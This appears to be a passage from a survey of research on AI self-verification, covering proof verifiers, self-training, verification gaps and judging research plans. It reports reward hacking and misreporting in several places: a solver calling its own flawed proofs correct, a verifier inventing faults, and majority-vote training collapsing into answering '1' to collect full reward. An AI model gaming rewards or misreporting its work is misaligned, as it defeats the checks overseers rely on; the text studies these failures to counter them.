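They collected 17,503 contest problems that call for a proof and had an earlier DeepSeek model write proofs for them. Mathematicians scored a sample of these. A complete and rigorous proof earned 1, a sound one with small gaps 0.5, and a fundamentally flawed one 0. The verifier learned to write a list of the faults in a proof and then give a score s′. Its reward was

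1 − |s′ − s|,

where s is the mathematicians' score.

Under this reward, a verifier that correctly gives a flawed proof 0 earns full marks even if the faults it lists are imaginary. Shao and colleagues added a second check, called meta-verification, to prevent this. Mathematicians graded a set of the verifier's reports, and a second model learned from these grades to judge whether the reported faults were real and justified the score. The researchers then multiplied the verifier's reward by this model's grade, so that inventing faults lowered the reward. The average grade of the verifier's reports rose from 0.85 to 0.96, while its scores for proofs stayed as accurate as before. The second model gave those grades, so they are weaker evidence than grades from mathematicians would be.

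The solver started as a copy of the verifier and earned a reward for proofs that the verifier scored highly. At first, when it had to write a proof and assess it in the same response, it tended to call the proof correct even if the separate verifier easily found flaws. Shao and colleagues therefore rewarded the assessment too. The proof's score counts for 76 per cent of the reward and the quality of the self-assessment for 24 per cent. If the second check gives full marks, the rewards work out as follows:

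| Verifier's score for the proof | Solver's score for its own proof | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1.00 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.62 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.50 |
| 0 | 0 | 0.24 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 |

The solver earns more reward for reporting a fault than for hiding it, and still more for fixing it. This gives it an incentive to look for mistakes before it finishes. If a proof can only be perfect or worthless, calling it perfect raises the expected reward only when the proof is more likely than not to be perfect.

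As the solver improved, its proofs contained subtler errors, and the verifier needed new labels to learn to catch them. Shao and colleagues obtained these labels by using more computation for checking. The verifier examines each new proof many times, and the second check is run several times on every report of a fault. If the second check confirms enough of the reports that give the lowest score, the proof receives that score. If it confirms no report of a fault, the proof receives a 1. Proofs with unclear results are sent to a mathematician or left out of the training set.

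Checking repeatedly catches subtle errors that a single check would miss, and confirming each reported error removes many of the resulting false alarms. In the last two rounds of training, this procedure completely replaced human labelling, and its labels agreed well with experts' labels in spot checks.

### What did the proof training achieve?

DeepSeekMath-V2 used a large search at inference to solve five of the six problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad. It solved four of six from the 2024 China Mathematical Olympiad, with partial credit on a fifth. On the 2024 Putnam, a contest for North American undergraduates, it scored 118 out of 120, while the best human score was 90. Mathematicians graded the proofs, which matters because a solver can learn to exploit weaknesses in the verifier used to train it.

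The search began with 64 proofs of each problem and 64 checks of each proof. In every later round, the system paired each of the 64 best proofs with eight of the reports from its checks, favouring reports that had found faults, and wrote a new version for each pair, making 512 new proofs per round. It stopped when a proof passed all 64 checks or after 16 rounds. If each new proof gets 64 checks, a single problem takes about 33,000 calls to the model per round and over half a million in 16 rounds. Shao and colleagues do not give the total computation used in training, so their results are not evidence for or against independence in the second sense.

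The contest scores also don't show that the training was necessary, since Huang and Yang's pipeline had already solved five problems from the same Olympiad using models with no special training in checking. The solver's assessments of its own proofs are better evidence. On problems it could not fully solve, it usually identified the real faults in its proofs. Shao and colleagues also had it write and revise 32 separate proofs for each of 31 hard Olympiad problems. The proofs it rated highest were much better than average, and quality improved as they allowed more revisions. However, DeepSeek's own verifier scored the proofs in this test, and Shao and colleagues did not compare the solver with the same model trained without the self-assessment reward.

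A later system used the second check in a similar way. *AdvancedMathBench* (2026) describes a 35-billion-parameter verifier trained with rewards from another model, which compared the verifier's reports with expert judgements. The verifier examines a proof eight times and accepts it only if it passes every time. It scored 82.1 on a version of F1, a measure that combines precision with the share of relevant cases found, and did substantially better than OpenAI's GPT-5.5 at a very high reasoning setting. Training a fairly small model to check can therefore make it a better judge than a leading general model, at least on mathematical proofs.

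### Does self-training add ability or only reliability?

By the end of its training, DeepSeek's system was learning from labels it had produced itself. A general objection to this kind of learning is that a model can't get information from its own output that it did not already contain. Huang, Block and colleagues (2024) accept this in *Self-Improvement in Language Models* and ask why self-training helps anyway. They argue that a model often rates answers better than it generates them, and that self-training makes it produce its highest-rated answers more often, which they call sharpening.

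The simplest rating in the paper is the probability that the model gives to a complete answer. Suppose a model starts its answer with the word A 60 per cent of the time and with B 40 per cent of the time. After A there are ten equally likely continuations, so each complete answer has a probability of 6 per cent. After B, one continuation follows 90 per cent of the time, so that answer has a probability of 36 per cent. A model that always picks the most likely next word starts with A and gives a 6 per cent answer, even though the answer starting with B is six times as likely. Sharpening trains the model to give the 36 per cent answer nearly every time.

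To reinforce its highest-rated answer, a model first has to find it among its samples. Huang and colleagues prove that in the worst case, any method that only draws samples and reads off their probabilities must draw more of them as that answer becomes rarer. In small experiments, they drew 50 answers to each problem from Microsoft's Phi-3.5-mini and fine-tuned the model on the most likely one. In relative terms, accuracy was 19 per cent higher on MATH but only 2 per cent higher on GSM8K than with picking the most likely word at each step.

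If this account covers all training in checking, such training only makes a model more consistent at what it can already do. But both main experiments in this section used information from outside the model. Chen and colleagues took their labels from an answer key, and DeepSeek's verifier began with scores from mathematicians.

The objection also proves less than it seems to. A theorem adds no information to the axioms it follows from, yet proving it may take years. Huang and colleagues themselves describe self-training as a way to overcome limits of computation rather than of information. Reliability also matters a great deal in long tasks, where errors compound. Sharpening still can't teach a model facts it never had, such as the date of an obscure battle. In practice, it also does little for problems where the model almost never produces a right answer or rates wrong answers above right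 ones.

### Rewarding agreement with the majority

In *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025) trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on its own majority votes, using no outside information. The model answered each problem 32 times, and every answer that matched the most common one earned a reward, whether or not it was correct.

At its best, this training roughly doubled the model's average score on three contest tests. With two of the three sets of training problems, it did about as well as training with the real answers. With DAPO, the third and hardest set, it reached 75 per cent of the final performance of training with real answers.

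But after about 400 to 600 steps on DAPO, accuracy began to fall and later collapsed, while the reward rose sharply. By step 1,200 the model was answering every problem with 1, surrounded by meaningless text. If all 32 answers to a problem matched, all 32 earned the reward, so the model could get the full reward without solving the problem.

Shafayat and colleagues found three ways to avoid the collapse. They could stop training in time by watching accuracy on a small set of problems with known answers, or train only on the easiest third of the problems. They could also train on the original model's majority answers without ever updating them, which worked about as well as updating them during training. Most of the gain therefore seems to come from teaching the model to give in one attempt the answer it would previously have reached by voting. Consistent with this, training the model on the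 test questions themselves, without the answers, made its majority vote only slightly more accurate.

The arithmetic of a single problem shows why voting sharpens. Ding (2026), in *Collective Dynamics of Self-Reinforcement*, considers a problem with two possible answers and a model that samples three times. If one of the answers has probability p, training pushes the model towards it with an average force proportional to

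p(1 − p)(2p − 1).

This is positive when p is above one half and negative when it is below, so the model moves towards whichever answer it already gives more often. If it is right 60 per cent of the time on a problem, it moves towards always being right, but at 40 per cent it moves towards always being wrong.

That explains why some answers get worse, but not why they all become the same. In *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, He, Zuo and colleagues (2026) found that training was stable with 128 or fewer problems, but with 512 or more the model consistently ended up exploiting the reward. Ding attributes this to the parameters that all the problems share. A slight preference for answering "1", for instance, affects every problem, so training on any of them can change it, while whatever is specific to one problem is learned only from that problem. With more problems, the model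 takes longer to settle on an answer to each one, which gives the shared preference more time to take over. In a small network, removing the shared preference prevented the collapse, and restoring it brought the collapse back. The theory was less good at predicting which networks would collapse.

He et al. tested several rewards based on a model's agreement with itself or its confidence. With all of them, performance rose and then fell, and the timing depended mainly on how well the model's initial confidence matched its accuracy. They also tried rewards from self-verification on tasks where checking an answer is easier than producing it. In those preliminary experiments, performance kept improving.

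## Does checking ability grow with scale?

A proof checker's accuracy doesn't depend on the size of the solver, but a language model may judge answers better as it grows. Even then, a larger model may gain less from judging its own answers, because it makes fewer mistakes and they may be harder to spot.

### The generation-verification gap

Song, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Mind the Gap*, gave the gain a formal definition. Let f(y|x) be the probability that solver f gives answer y to problem x, and let J(f) be its average score, which on maths problems is its accuracy. A verifier g rates each answer, and a rule w turns the rating u_g(x, y) into a weight. The simplest rule gives a weight of 1 to answers above some threshold and 0 to the rest. Multiplying f(y|x) by the weights, and rescaling so that the probabilities add up to 1 again, gives a reweighted solver, f[w(u_g)]. The generation-verification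 gap is then

gap(f, g) = J(f[w(u_g)]) − J(f).

A solver that is already right 99 per cent of the time can't gain more than one point, however good the verifier. The relative gap allows for this by dividing the improvement on each problem by the largest improvement possible, and then averaging over the problems:

average over x of (J_x(f[w(u_g)]) − J_x(f)) / (1 − J_x(f)),

where J_x is the accuracy on problem x. If a solver is right 60 per cent of the time on every problem, and 75 per cent of the answers that pass the filter are right, the gap is 15 points and the relative gap is 37.5 per cent.

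Song and colleagues measured both gaps on base models, which have learned only to predict text, from the Qwen, Llama and Yi families. Each model wrote 128 answers to every problem in GSM8K and MATH and judged each answer once. When the models reasoned in writing before giving a mark out of ten, the relative gap rose by roughly the same amount with each tenfold increase in pre-training compute. The absolute gap showed no such trend. The smallest models, such as the half-billion-parameter Qwen-2, gained nothing from nearly all the judging methods, although they could solve some of the problems.

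For the models of 2024, checking ability did depend on scale. Verifiers with more pre-training compute also produced larger gaps when the solver was held fixed. With the verifier fixed, the gap shrank as the solver improved.

On trivia questions, the gap vanished at every model size. The largest Qwen-2 model answered 41 per cent of them correctly, and filtering changed each model's accuracy by less than one percentage point. Song and colleagues argue that a model either learned the fact in training or did not, so looking at the answer again adds nothing. *The Future of Facts* (2026), however, reports that a gap does appear in experiments with invented facts, but only within a certain range of exposure to those facts in training.

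The sudoku result fits less well with the idea that checking is easier than solving. Checking a four-by-four sudoku only means looking for repeated numbers, yet only the largest models gained from it. Qwen-2 with 72 billion parameters improved from 8.8 to 25.8 per cent, while the 7-billion version stayed at about 2 per cent. Song and colleagues suggest that most models' training text included examples of people checking arithmetic but not sudokus. If so, exposure to such examples matters as well as size, though they proposed this explanation after seeing the results.

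### Verifier gain in 37 models

Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025) studied this question in *When Does Verification Pay Off?* using newer models and a simpler measure, verifier gain. Verifier gain is the verifier's precision minus the solver's accuracy, and it should predict how much accuracy improves when a system draws answers until the verifier accepts one.

To test the prediction, they ran the procedure with all 144 pairings of 12 fairly small models. They allowed up to ten tries per problem and kept the last answer if the verifier accepted none. The actual gains followed the predicted ones, more closely with ten tries than with three. One round of judgements is therefore enough to compare verifiers.

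The full study covered 37 models from seven families, with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. Base models and their further-trained versions were counted as separate families. The nine tests were two sets of maths problems, three kinds of generated puzzle or calculation, and four tests of common sense or academic knowledge. In the main comparison, 21 further-trained models judged their own answers, those of other models in the same family, and those of models in other families.

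Verifier accuracy rose with model size, and better solvers were generally better verifiers. Larger models rejected fewer correct answers but did not reliably accept fewer wrong ones. Better solvers accepted more of the wrong answers written by themselves or by models in the same family, and slightly fewer of those from other families.

Gains followed the same pattern, with models gaining least from checking their own answers, somewhat more from checking those of related models, and most from checking those of other families. Better solvers gained no more from checking themselves than worse ones did, and the strongest families, Qwen3 and DeepSeek, gained almost nothing. Lu and colleagues also compared Qwen models before and after reasoning training. They found that the training made the models better at solving problems and at judging other families' answers, but reduced what they gained from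 judging their own.

The "DeepSeek" models are Qwen models trained on DeepSeek-R1's output, so some pairs counted as unrelated are both based on Qwen. That probably makes the advantage of an unrelated verifier look smaller than it is.

### How the two studies fit together

Lu and colleagues noticed that their result seems to contradict the earlier finding that self-checking paid off more with scale. They attribute the difference to the earlier study's use of older models. In their own results, the older Llama3 and Qwen2.5 families also gained more from self-verification than the newer ones. They suspected that the newer models were already checking their work while solving, so they searched the models' answers for phrases such as "let me check", "wait" and "that's wrong". At least one such phrase appeared in 96 per cent of Qwen3's outputs and 73 per cent of DeepSeek's, compared with 1 to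 2 per cent for Llama3 and Qwen2.5.

This explanation is plausible, but a keyword search is a crude measure of checking. A single "wait" counts as a check, and many of the reflections that follow one only confirm a step that was already right.

The choice of measure probably accounts for part of the conflict too. The earlier trend appeared only in the relative gap, while verifier gain is absolute. A verifier that accepts 90 per cent of right answers and 20 per cent of wrong ones would raise a solver's accuracy from 50 to 82 per cent, or from 90 to 98. The gain is smaller for the stronger solver, at 8 points rather than 32, but the share of errors removed is larger, at 76 per cent rather than 64. Absolute gains can therefore shrink as models improve even if their judgement stays the same. But this doesn't explain why better solvers accept more of their own wrong answers, which Lu and colleagues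 measured directly.

### Shared mistakes or checks already made?

One explanation is that a model accepts errors that resemble its own reasoning. To test this, Lu and colleagues converted each solution into a list of numbers representing its content, then used the lists to measure how similar pairs of models' solutions were. The more similar the solutions, the more often one model accepted the other's wrong answers. For models from different families, the gain from checking also fell as similarity rose. This is a correlation, and models that write similar solutions may also be similar in other ways, such as ability.

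The other explanation is that a reasoning model has already done the checks it can do, so checking again finds little. This fits Zou and colleagues' finding that two extra checks helped DeepSeek-Flash only when it answered without extended reasoning.

Another possible explanation is that strong solvers' errors are hard for any verifier to catch. In *Variation in Verification*, Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) had 15 models judge one another's answers to problems in maths, general knowledge and logic. As solvers got stronger, verifiers rejected a much smaller share of their wrong answers. A strong model that checks itself is always checking a strong solver's answers, whereas Lu and colleagues' figures for other families average over many weaker solvers. Some of the advantage of checking other families may come from errors that are easier to catch.

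To tell these apart, an experimenter can collect wrong answers from several models, hide which model wrote each one, and have every model judge them all. In *Verification Mirage*, Jin, Zhao and colleagues (2026) did this with six small models that answer questions about medical images. After adjusting for how lenient each verifier was and how convincing each model's errors were, they found that all six models were more likely to accept their own errors, with odds 2.3 to 8.5 times as high as for other models' errors. For example, a model that accepted half of the other models' wrong answers would accept 70 to 90 per cent of its own.

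The bias seems to come more from models making the same mistake twice than from their seeing the earlier answer. When Jin and colleagues had the models solve the same questions again without seeing the wrong answer, 79 per cent of the new answers repeated the old error or agreed with it. Some of that would happen by chance on questions with only a few possible answers. This is good evidence for shared mistakes, though only in small models and on a task where checking largely means looking at the picture again.

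Mathematics may be different. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) tests how much of models' apparent preference for their own answers their uncertainty as judges could explain. On MATH500, accounting for this uncertainty removed almost 99 per cent of the apparent preference. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic knowledge, a significant preference remained in seven of the 11 models.

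None of these experiments tests whether self-verification adds little because the model already made the useful checks while solving the problem. A direct test would have one reasoning model solve the same problems with and without checking along the way, then have that model and an equally able second model judge both sets of answers. If self-verification helps again once the earlier checks are removed, and the first model judges as well as the second, the earlier checks had already provided the gain. If the second model catches more errors in both sets, the cause is that the first model makes the same mistakes when checking as when solving. If neither catches many, the remaining errors are hard to detect. The present evidence suggests that all three explanations play a part, with shared mistakes between solving and checking mattering most on questions of knowledge and perception.

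### Frontier models in 2026

Much stronger models have since appeared, and the best measurements of their judgement come from mathematical proofs. *AdvancedMathBench* compares how well 11 models write proofs with how well they judge them, using 31 doctoral-level problems and 91 proofs that experts had marked. Six of the models show the range:

| Model | Problems proved | Sound proofs accepted | Flawed proofs rejected for valid reasons |
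|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 (highest reasoning setting) | 62% | 53% | 64% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 51% | 96% | 47% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 49% | 68% | 63% |
| GLM-5.2 | 36% | 82% | 58% |
| Intern-S2-Preview-35B | 22% | 96% | 34% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 6% | 96% | 32% |

Across all 11 models, skill at writing proofs hardly predicted overall skill at judging them (a rank correlation of 0.21, where 1 means identical rankings), but it did predict how many flawed proofs a model rejected (0.78). The two results differ because the best proof writer, GPT-5.5, was also far too strict. In the larger test of 888 proofs, it rejected 95 sound ones, 94 of them over conventional omissions and other trivial faults. Finding real errors seems to improve with general ability, but knowing which faults matter is a separate skill.

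GPT-5.5 also often missed kinds of error that were less common in its own work. Faulty reasoning and incomplete arguments accounted for 30 per cent of its own failed proofs but 88 per cent of the flawed proofs it accepted. The proofs it checked came from many models, however, so the difference may partly reflect how common such errors were among them.

A second model also helps at the frontier. In *TCS-BENCH*, Paparas, van Wijland and colleagues (2026) ran the same proof-writing system on two Google models, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3.7 Flash, over 300 theorems from recent computer science papers. Each model solved about 55 per cent. One model then critiqued the other's proof eight times, and if no more than half of the critiques approved the proof, the system submitted the critic's own proof instead. This raised the score to 71 per cent, close to the 72.3 per cent that a perfect choice between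 the two proofs would have given.

These totals imply that for 107 theorems, exactly one of the two models had a correct proof, and the system chose that proof in 103 cases. Both models come from the same company, so a verifier need not come from a different developer. But the experiment doesn't compare this pairing with two runs of a single model. The proofs were also graded by another Gemini model, which had the published proof of each theorem and agreed with experts over 90 per cent of the time.

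It is hard to tell whether a second model helps because it is different from the first or because it is a better reviewer. Song (2026), in *When Does a Second Model Help?*, planted 150 errors in 30 samples of code, tutorials and scripts written by Claude Opus 4.6. Two fresh reviews by Claude found 42.7 per cent of the errors, while one review by Claude and one by another company's model found 56.7 per cent. The mixed pair was not significantly better than two reviews by GPT-5.4, the strongest outside model, and a lightweight outside model did no better than Claude reviewing itself. The study is small and has a single author. Song also cites a finding by Kim and colleagues that larger and more accurate models tend to make more similar errors. If that continues, outside verifiers will become less useful as models improve.

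Frontier agents now seem to have the habit of checking. *Can Terminal Agents Trust Their Own Verification?* (2026) examines ten agents that work through a computer's command line. They checked their finished work 99.5 per cent of the time, but many errors survived, and the agents repaired only about half of those they found. Agents that repaired more errors also completed more tasks, with a correlation of 0.98. Herd's missing habits are therefore not the main problem in this setting, and fixing an error may take much the same skill as doing the task correctly.

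### Do better models make their errors easier to spot?

A verifier's task also depends on how the solver explains its answer. *Justified or Just Convincing?* (Zhu, Truong and colleagues, 2026) defines error verifiability as how well an explanation helps a reader tell right answers from wrong ones. A rater judges each answer first without the explanation and then with it. The score is the accuracy of the second judgement, averaged equally over four groups based on whether the answer was right and whether the first judgement was correct. A rater who approves every answer after reading its explanation therefore scores only 0.5.

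Zhu and colleagues followed two models with 7 and 8 billion parameters through four stages of training, using three small commercial models as raters. Accuracy on grade-school maths rose by up to 56 points, while verifiability barely changed and in one respect got worse. After the 8-billion model had trained on worked examples, its explanations helped the raters catch 72 per cent of the wrong answers that had fooled them at first. After a further stage that taught it to write the responses people prefer, they caught only 60 per cent. In a comparison of seven models, the most accurate ones tended to have the least verifiable errors.

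Zhu and colleagues suggest that more fluent explanations make wrong answers more convincing. Another likely cause is that a better model gets the easy questions right, so its remaining errors are on questions that are hard to judge. Grouping the answers by the rater's first verdict only roughly corrects for this. People did no better than the machine raters. In a test with 19 students, they judged 84 per cent of maths answers correctly without explanations and 81 per cent with them.

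Rewriting the explanations more clearly did not reliably help. On maths problems, pointing out where the explanation disagreed with the model's other attempts raised the score by 0.02 to 0.08. On factual questions, having a stronger model check each claim helped. These two methods give the reader information that the original explanation lacked.

### How much can developers change without scaling?

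Small models can judge proofs fairly well, which suggests that checking ability does not come only from scale. *Do We Need Frontier Models to Verify Mathematical Proofs?* (Naik, Shabadi and colleagues, 2026) compared four open models with GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro on Olympiad-level proofs that people had graded. Each model's score was the average of the share of sound proofs it accepted and the share of flawed proofs it rejected, so guessing would score 50 per cent. The weakest model, Qwen3.5 with 35 billion parameters, scored 76.6 per cent, and Gemini scored 87.7 per cent in its best setting. Qwen's improvement over guessing was therefore about 70 per cent as large as Gemini's. Qwen scored lower almost entirely because it accepted more flawed proofs.

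The small models improved a good deal with better instructions. Naik and colleagues combined 12 judgements from eight prompts, each of which had the model examine the proof differently, and accepted a proof if at least eight judgements approved. This raised the Qwen model's score from 75.5 to 85.2 per cent on one set of proofs, slightly above the frontier models, which used a single prompt. The method takes 12 calls instead of one, so it uses more inference compute in place of a larger model.

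Training can achieve more. The 35-billion-parameter verifier in *AdvancedMathBench* began with a balanced score of 61.5 on proofs kept back for testing. Reinforcement learning with a few thousand marked proofs raised its score to 79.1 with a single check per proof, compared with 70.6 for GPT-5.5. The small verifier may have trained on other proofs of the same problems, which would give it an advantage. Chen and colleagues also found that training in verification made even small models much more accurate at judging answers, and that it improved their error detection more than training in solving problems did.

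But a model needs some ability before checking helps. Zhou and colleagues found that a verifier's skill at solving problems hardly affected its judgement on easy problems but steadily improved it on problems of medium difficulty. On hard problems, greater skill helped only above a certain threshold. The smallest models in the 2024 study, which gained nothing from judging their own answers, were probably below that threshold for most of the problems they attempted.

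Checking is therefore partly a by-product of scale and partly a skill that developers can improve separately. Without enough scale, a verifier lacks the knowledge to follow the argument it is judging. Above that level, training, better instructions and a verifier with different weaknesses can each improve checking as much as a considerably larger model would. Checking by models is still not independent of scale in the third sense, because only exact verifiers, such as proof checkers, work equally well at every size. But contrary to a pure scaling view, models clearly do not learn to judge as well as they could just by growing or by learning to solve problems.

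## Which kinds of work gain least from checking?

Work tends to gain least from checking when it doesn't contain the information needed to check it. A completed sudoku grid does contain that information, because each of its 27 rows, columns and boxes must have every digit from 1 to 9 once, and a single repeat proves the grid wrong. But if a model gives a half-remembered date for a battle, such as 1643, there are no steps to inspect. Checking may reveal a conflict with something else in the model's memory, such as the death of one of the commanders in 1640, but otherwise the model can only consult the same memory again. With a research plan, a careful reader may notice that an experiment is too small, but whether the plan is worth a year's work often depends on results that don't exist yet.

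Irving conceded that some valuable thoughts cannot be put into a checkable form. Facts and research plans are among them, and they are common enough to seriously limit his proposal unless something outside the model can check them.

### Recognising facts that a model can't recall

When Song and colleagues had models filter their own trivia answers, accuracy changed by less than one percentage point. Yet people often recognise a name they could not have recalled, and *The Future of Facts* reports the same pattern in language models. Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre measured recall as the average probability that a model gives the right answer to a question. For recognition, they supposed that a user proposes an answer, which is wrong with probability α. The model's score is then

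(1 − α) × P(accepts a right answer) + α × P(rejects a wrong answer) − max(α, 1 − α).

The last term subtracts the accuracy of a model that always gives the likelier verdict.

OpenAI's GPT-5.4 recalled the final scores of NBA basketball games from around 2013 50 per cent of the time. When judging proposed scores, it accepted 80 per cent of the correct ones and rejected 88 per cent of the wrong ones. If half the proposed scores are wrong, its judgements are right 84 per cent of the time, 34 percentage points better than guessing. If only a tenth are wrong, its judgements are right 81 per cent of the time, whereas approving every score would be right 90 per cent of the time.

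To control how often a fact appeared in a model's training data, the researchers invented 150 facts, such as "Hoibalbali cures Blue Striped Axzazari disease." They fine-tuned eight open models with 3 to 14 billion parameters on ten paraphrases of each fact and then tested recall and recognition with questions that were not in the training text.

Every model learned to recognise the facts before it could recall them. With enough repetition, recall usually caught up, though in one of the smallest models it lagged throughout. None of this was visible in the training loss. When the researchers then trained the models on unrelated facts, recall collapsed, while recognition declined more slowly and then levelled off, remaining higher in the larger models.

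After training that changed a fact, the models stopped giving the old answer but still accepted it as correct, along with the new one. The new training text didn't state that the old answer was now wrong, and real updates often don't either. A verifier that relies on memory may therefore approve outdated answers.

The researchers could not control what leading models had read, so they tested them on records from 2002 to 2024 that the web covers to different degrees: S&P 500 closing prices, NBA scores and winning lottery numbers. GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3 Flash could neither recall nor recognise the most obscure facts, could only recognise somewhat better-known ones, and could do both with the best-known. They could not do both with lottery numbers from any year. More reasoning barely changed recall or overall recognition, which is unsurprising if a fact offers no steps to reason through. It did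 make OpenAI's models more likely to accept answers, whether right or wrong.

These results are compatible with Song and colleagues' finding, because recognising a right answer that someone else supplies is different from catching one's own wrong answer. If GPT-5.4 judged its own basketball scores as well as it judged the proposed ones, keeping only the answers it approved would raise its accuracy from 50 to 87 per cent. But Davidson and colleagues made up the wrong scores in this test, and they did not test selection among a model's own answers. A model's own wrong answers are probably harder to reject, because they come from the memory it would use to check them. Recognition is therefore likely to help most when the right answer comes from outside, such as from a user or a search engine.

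### Open-ended work with written rules

Some open-ended tasks have rules that anyone can write down, which should make the results easier to check. In *Illusions of reflection*, Weatherhead, Salim and Belbasis (2025) asked eight models to write new questions in the style of the Cognitive Reflection Test, a set of trick questions used in psychology. In the best-known question, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. The ball seems to cost 10 cents but actually costs 5. To be valid, a new question had to have a tempting wrong answer, a single right answer and clear wording, and could not copy a published test question.

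In each session a model either wrote four questions or found four existing trick questions from outside the test. Three language models judged them, and a question failed if any judge objected. The system then told the model which questions had failed. The model explained the failures, wrote advice for itself and tried again. The last column of this table shows what a second try would achieve if it succeeded exactly as often as the first:

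| Task | Valid at first | Valid after the retry | Expected from a second try alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writing new questions | 17.2% | 28.1% | 31.4% |
| Finding existing ones | 28.9% | 60.2% | 49.4% |
| Both together | 23.0% | 44.1% | 40.4% |

Reflection nearly doubled the share of valid questions, but a second try alone explains most of the gain. The models did better than a second try would predict only in the finding task. The comparison is slightly biased against reflection, because the models retried only the questions they had failed, and some of those probably came from harder sessions. But just telling a model to replace its failed questions worked about as well as two of the three kinds of written advice.

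Of the 567 retries that failed, 85 per cent had the same kind of fault as before, but a few kinds of fault were so common that chance alone would have produced 75 per cent. Calculated from the scores for each model, the average gain was about 22 points for both the five reasoning models and the other three. Weatherhead and colleagues also report a slight disadvantage for reasoning models, but the average gains behind that result are much smaller than the gains they list for each model.

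In one case, OpenAI's o4-mini chose a riddle about lily pads that double in area every day. It reasoned that the riddle was not part of the test, although it is one of the original questions, and made the same choice for the same reason on its second attempt. The rule against copying is clear, but applying it requires knowing what the test contains. Models can list the original questions when asked, so o4-mini probably had the knowledge and didn't consult it. This looks like the kind of missing habit that Herd describes, and a short program with a list of the questions would catch the error.

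The models date from 2025 or earlier. The verdicts are uncertain because the judges agreed only moderately with people (0.54 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect). A single objection was also enough to fail a question, so some good questions were probably rejected.

### Judging research plans

No list or program can settle which of two research plans is better. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested whether models could at least match expert opinion about proposals for AI safety research, which aims to prevent harm from AI systems. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 135 proposals in response to 45 questions. Ten researchers with six months to four years of experience in the field scored the proposals from 1 to 5, discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores.

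The experts found the task hard too. Before the discussions, they agreed about which of two proposals was better only 53 per cent of the time, close to chance. Afterwards they agreed 49 per cent of the time overall, but 68 per cent when the researcher reported strong confidence. Baig and colleagues kept only confident judgements where the two scores differed by at least two points, and used no proposal in more than ten pairs. For the remaining 92 pairs, they estimate that another researcher would agree with the label 77 per cent of the time.

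The best model, Claude Fable 5, agreed with the labels on 60 per cent of the pairs. With so few pairs, the margin of error is about ten points either way, so this is barely better than chance. No other model could be distinguished from chance. Claude Opus 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scored near chance despite being among the best models on general tests of AI agents, so strong general ability does not seem to guarantee this kind of judgement.

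Some of the errors occurred because the models gave a lot of weight to how well a proposal answered the question behind it. Their instructions, which were the same as the researchers', said not to focus on this. Fable 5 was right on 69 per cent of the 74 pairs whose proposals answered different questions, which implies that it was right on only about a quarter of the 18 pairs whose proposals answered the same question. Hiding the question raised the models' scores on those 18 pairs by 17 points. Developers could correct a bias like this without a larger model.

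TASTE also measures agreement rather than truth, because nobody carried out the proposals to see which worked. Transcripts of the discussions show that in 17 per cent of disagreements one researcher had misread the proposal, and in 9 per cent one did not know of relevant earlier work. Rereading the proposal or searching the literature would fix those. Another 23 per cent came from different expectations about, for example, how well a technique would work, which an experiment might settle. In 21 per cent, the researchers gave different weight to importance, novelty and the chance of success, and it is hard to see what evidence would resolve that.

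A reader of the *TASTE* post on the forum LessWrong objected that the test was too restrictive for both the researchers and Fable 5. The researchers had about ten minutes per proposal, including discussion, and Fable 5 wrote little and apparently could not search the web. More time might raise both scores, and the gap between them could widen or narrow.

### When models do the whole job

Epoch AI, a research group that studies AI progress, tested judgement as part of complete tasks. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) gave six models tasks from Epoch's own work and graded the results by hand against the standard for employees. None met it, not even Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, which have the highest scores on Epoch's index of benchmark results.

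In research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, relied on their first attempts and struggled to identify the key findings. They also rated their own output above better human work. Methods that work elsewhere are less effective here because a verifier has nothing to choose from if a model stops at its first attempt, and a model that ranks its own draft above a better alternative would discard the improvement. Epoch's standards are those of one organisation, though, and some, such as its style for graphics, are partly a matter of taste.

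### What can replace the missing check?

Looking up a fact is the obvious substitute for checking it. This would also improve capability without scale, since a small model with a good source does not need to store more facts. But the tests above give little evidence of how well this works. Davidson and colleagues did not test retrieval, and they point out that a model still has to choose among the sources it finds, many of which are now written by language models. A model that accepts both an old answer and its replacement may choose badly when a search returns both.

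A second model is a weaker substitute. Gemini 3 Flash and GPT-5.4 each got more than 90 per cent of the share-price facts right, but they were wrong on the same facts more than twice as often as they would be if their errors were independent.

Written criteria help some models more than others. In Baig and colleagues' tests, the researchers' scoring guide raised Fable 5 from 46 to 60 per cent but GPT-5.6 Sol only from 46 to 48. Adding examples of the researchers' judgements raised Sol to 54 per cent and lowered Claude Opus 5 from 51 to 41. Kimi K3 had the highest score in any version, 66 per cent, with both the guide and the examples. Models given examples often relied on shortcuts, such as noting which techniques a particular researcher liked. Longer reasoning raised Fable 5 from 48 to 60 per cent but did not reliably help the other models.

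Developers can also train a judge on how earlier research fared. *TastyBench* (2025) found that leading models were bad at predicting how quickly papers would gain citations. *Today's Overview* (2026), a digest of AI research, describes a judge trained on 700,000 pairs of highly cited and less cited papers. It predicted a paper's impact better than GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro did, including in later years and in fields it had not trained on. So this skill, too, improves with training as well as with scale. But citations also reflect fashion and fame, and *TastyBench* questions whether they are a good measure of research quality. The judge's developers then used it to train a model that proposes research ideas, which could reward ideas that merely look likely to attract citations.

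Quick experiments with a clear measure of success are probably the strongest substitute for checking. In August 2026 Anthropic reported on automated researchers built from Claude Opus 4.8. Each one searched the literature for ways to reduce a fault such as deception in a small open model, trained the model for about half an hour on one chip, and measured the result on a benchmark instead of relying on a fallible human judge. Opus 4.8 did no better than chance on TASTE, but here it did not have to predict which methods were promising, because it could try many and keep the ones that scored well.

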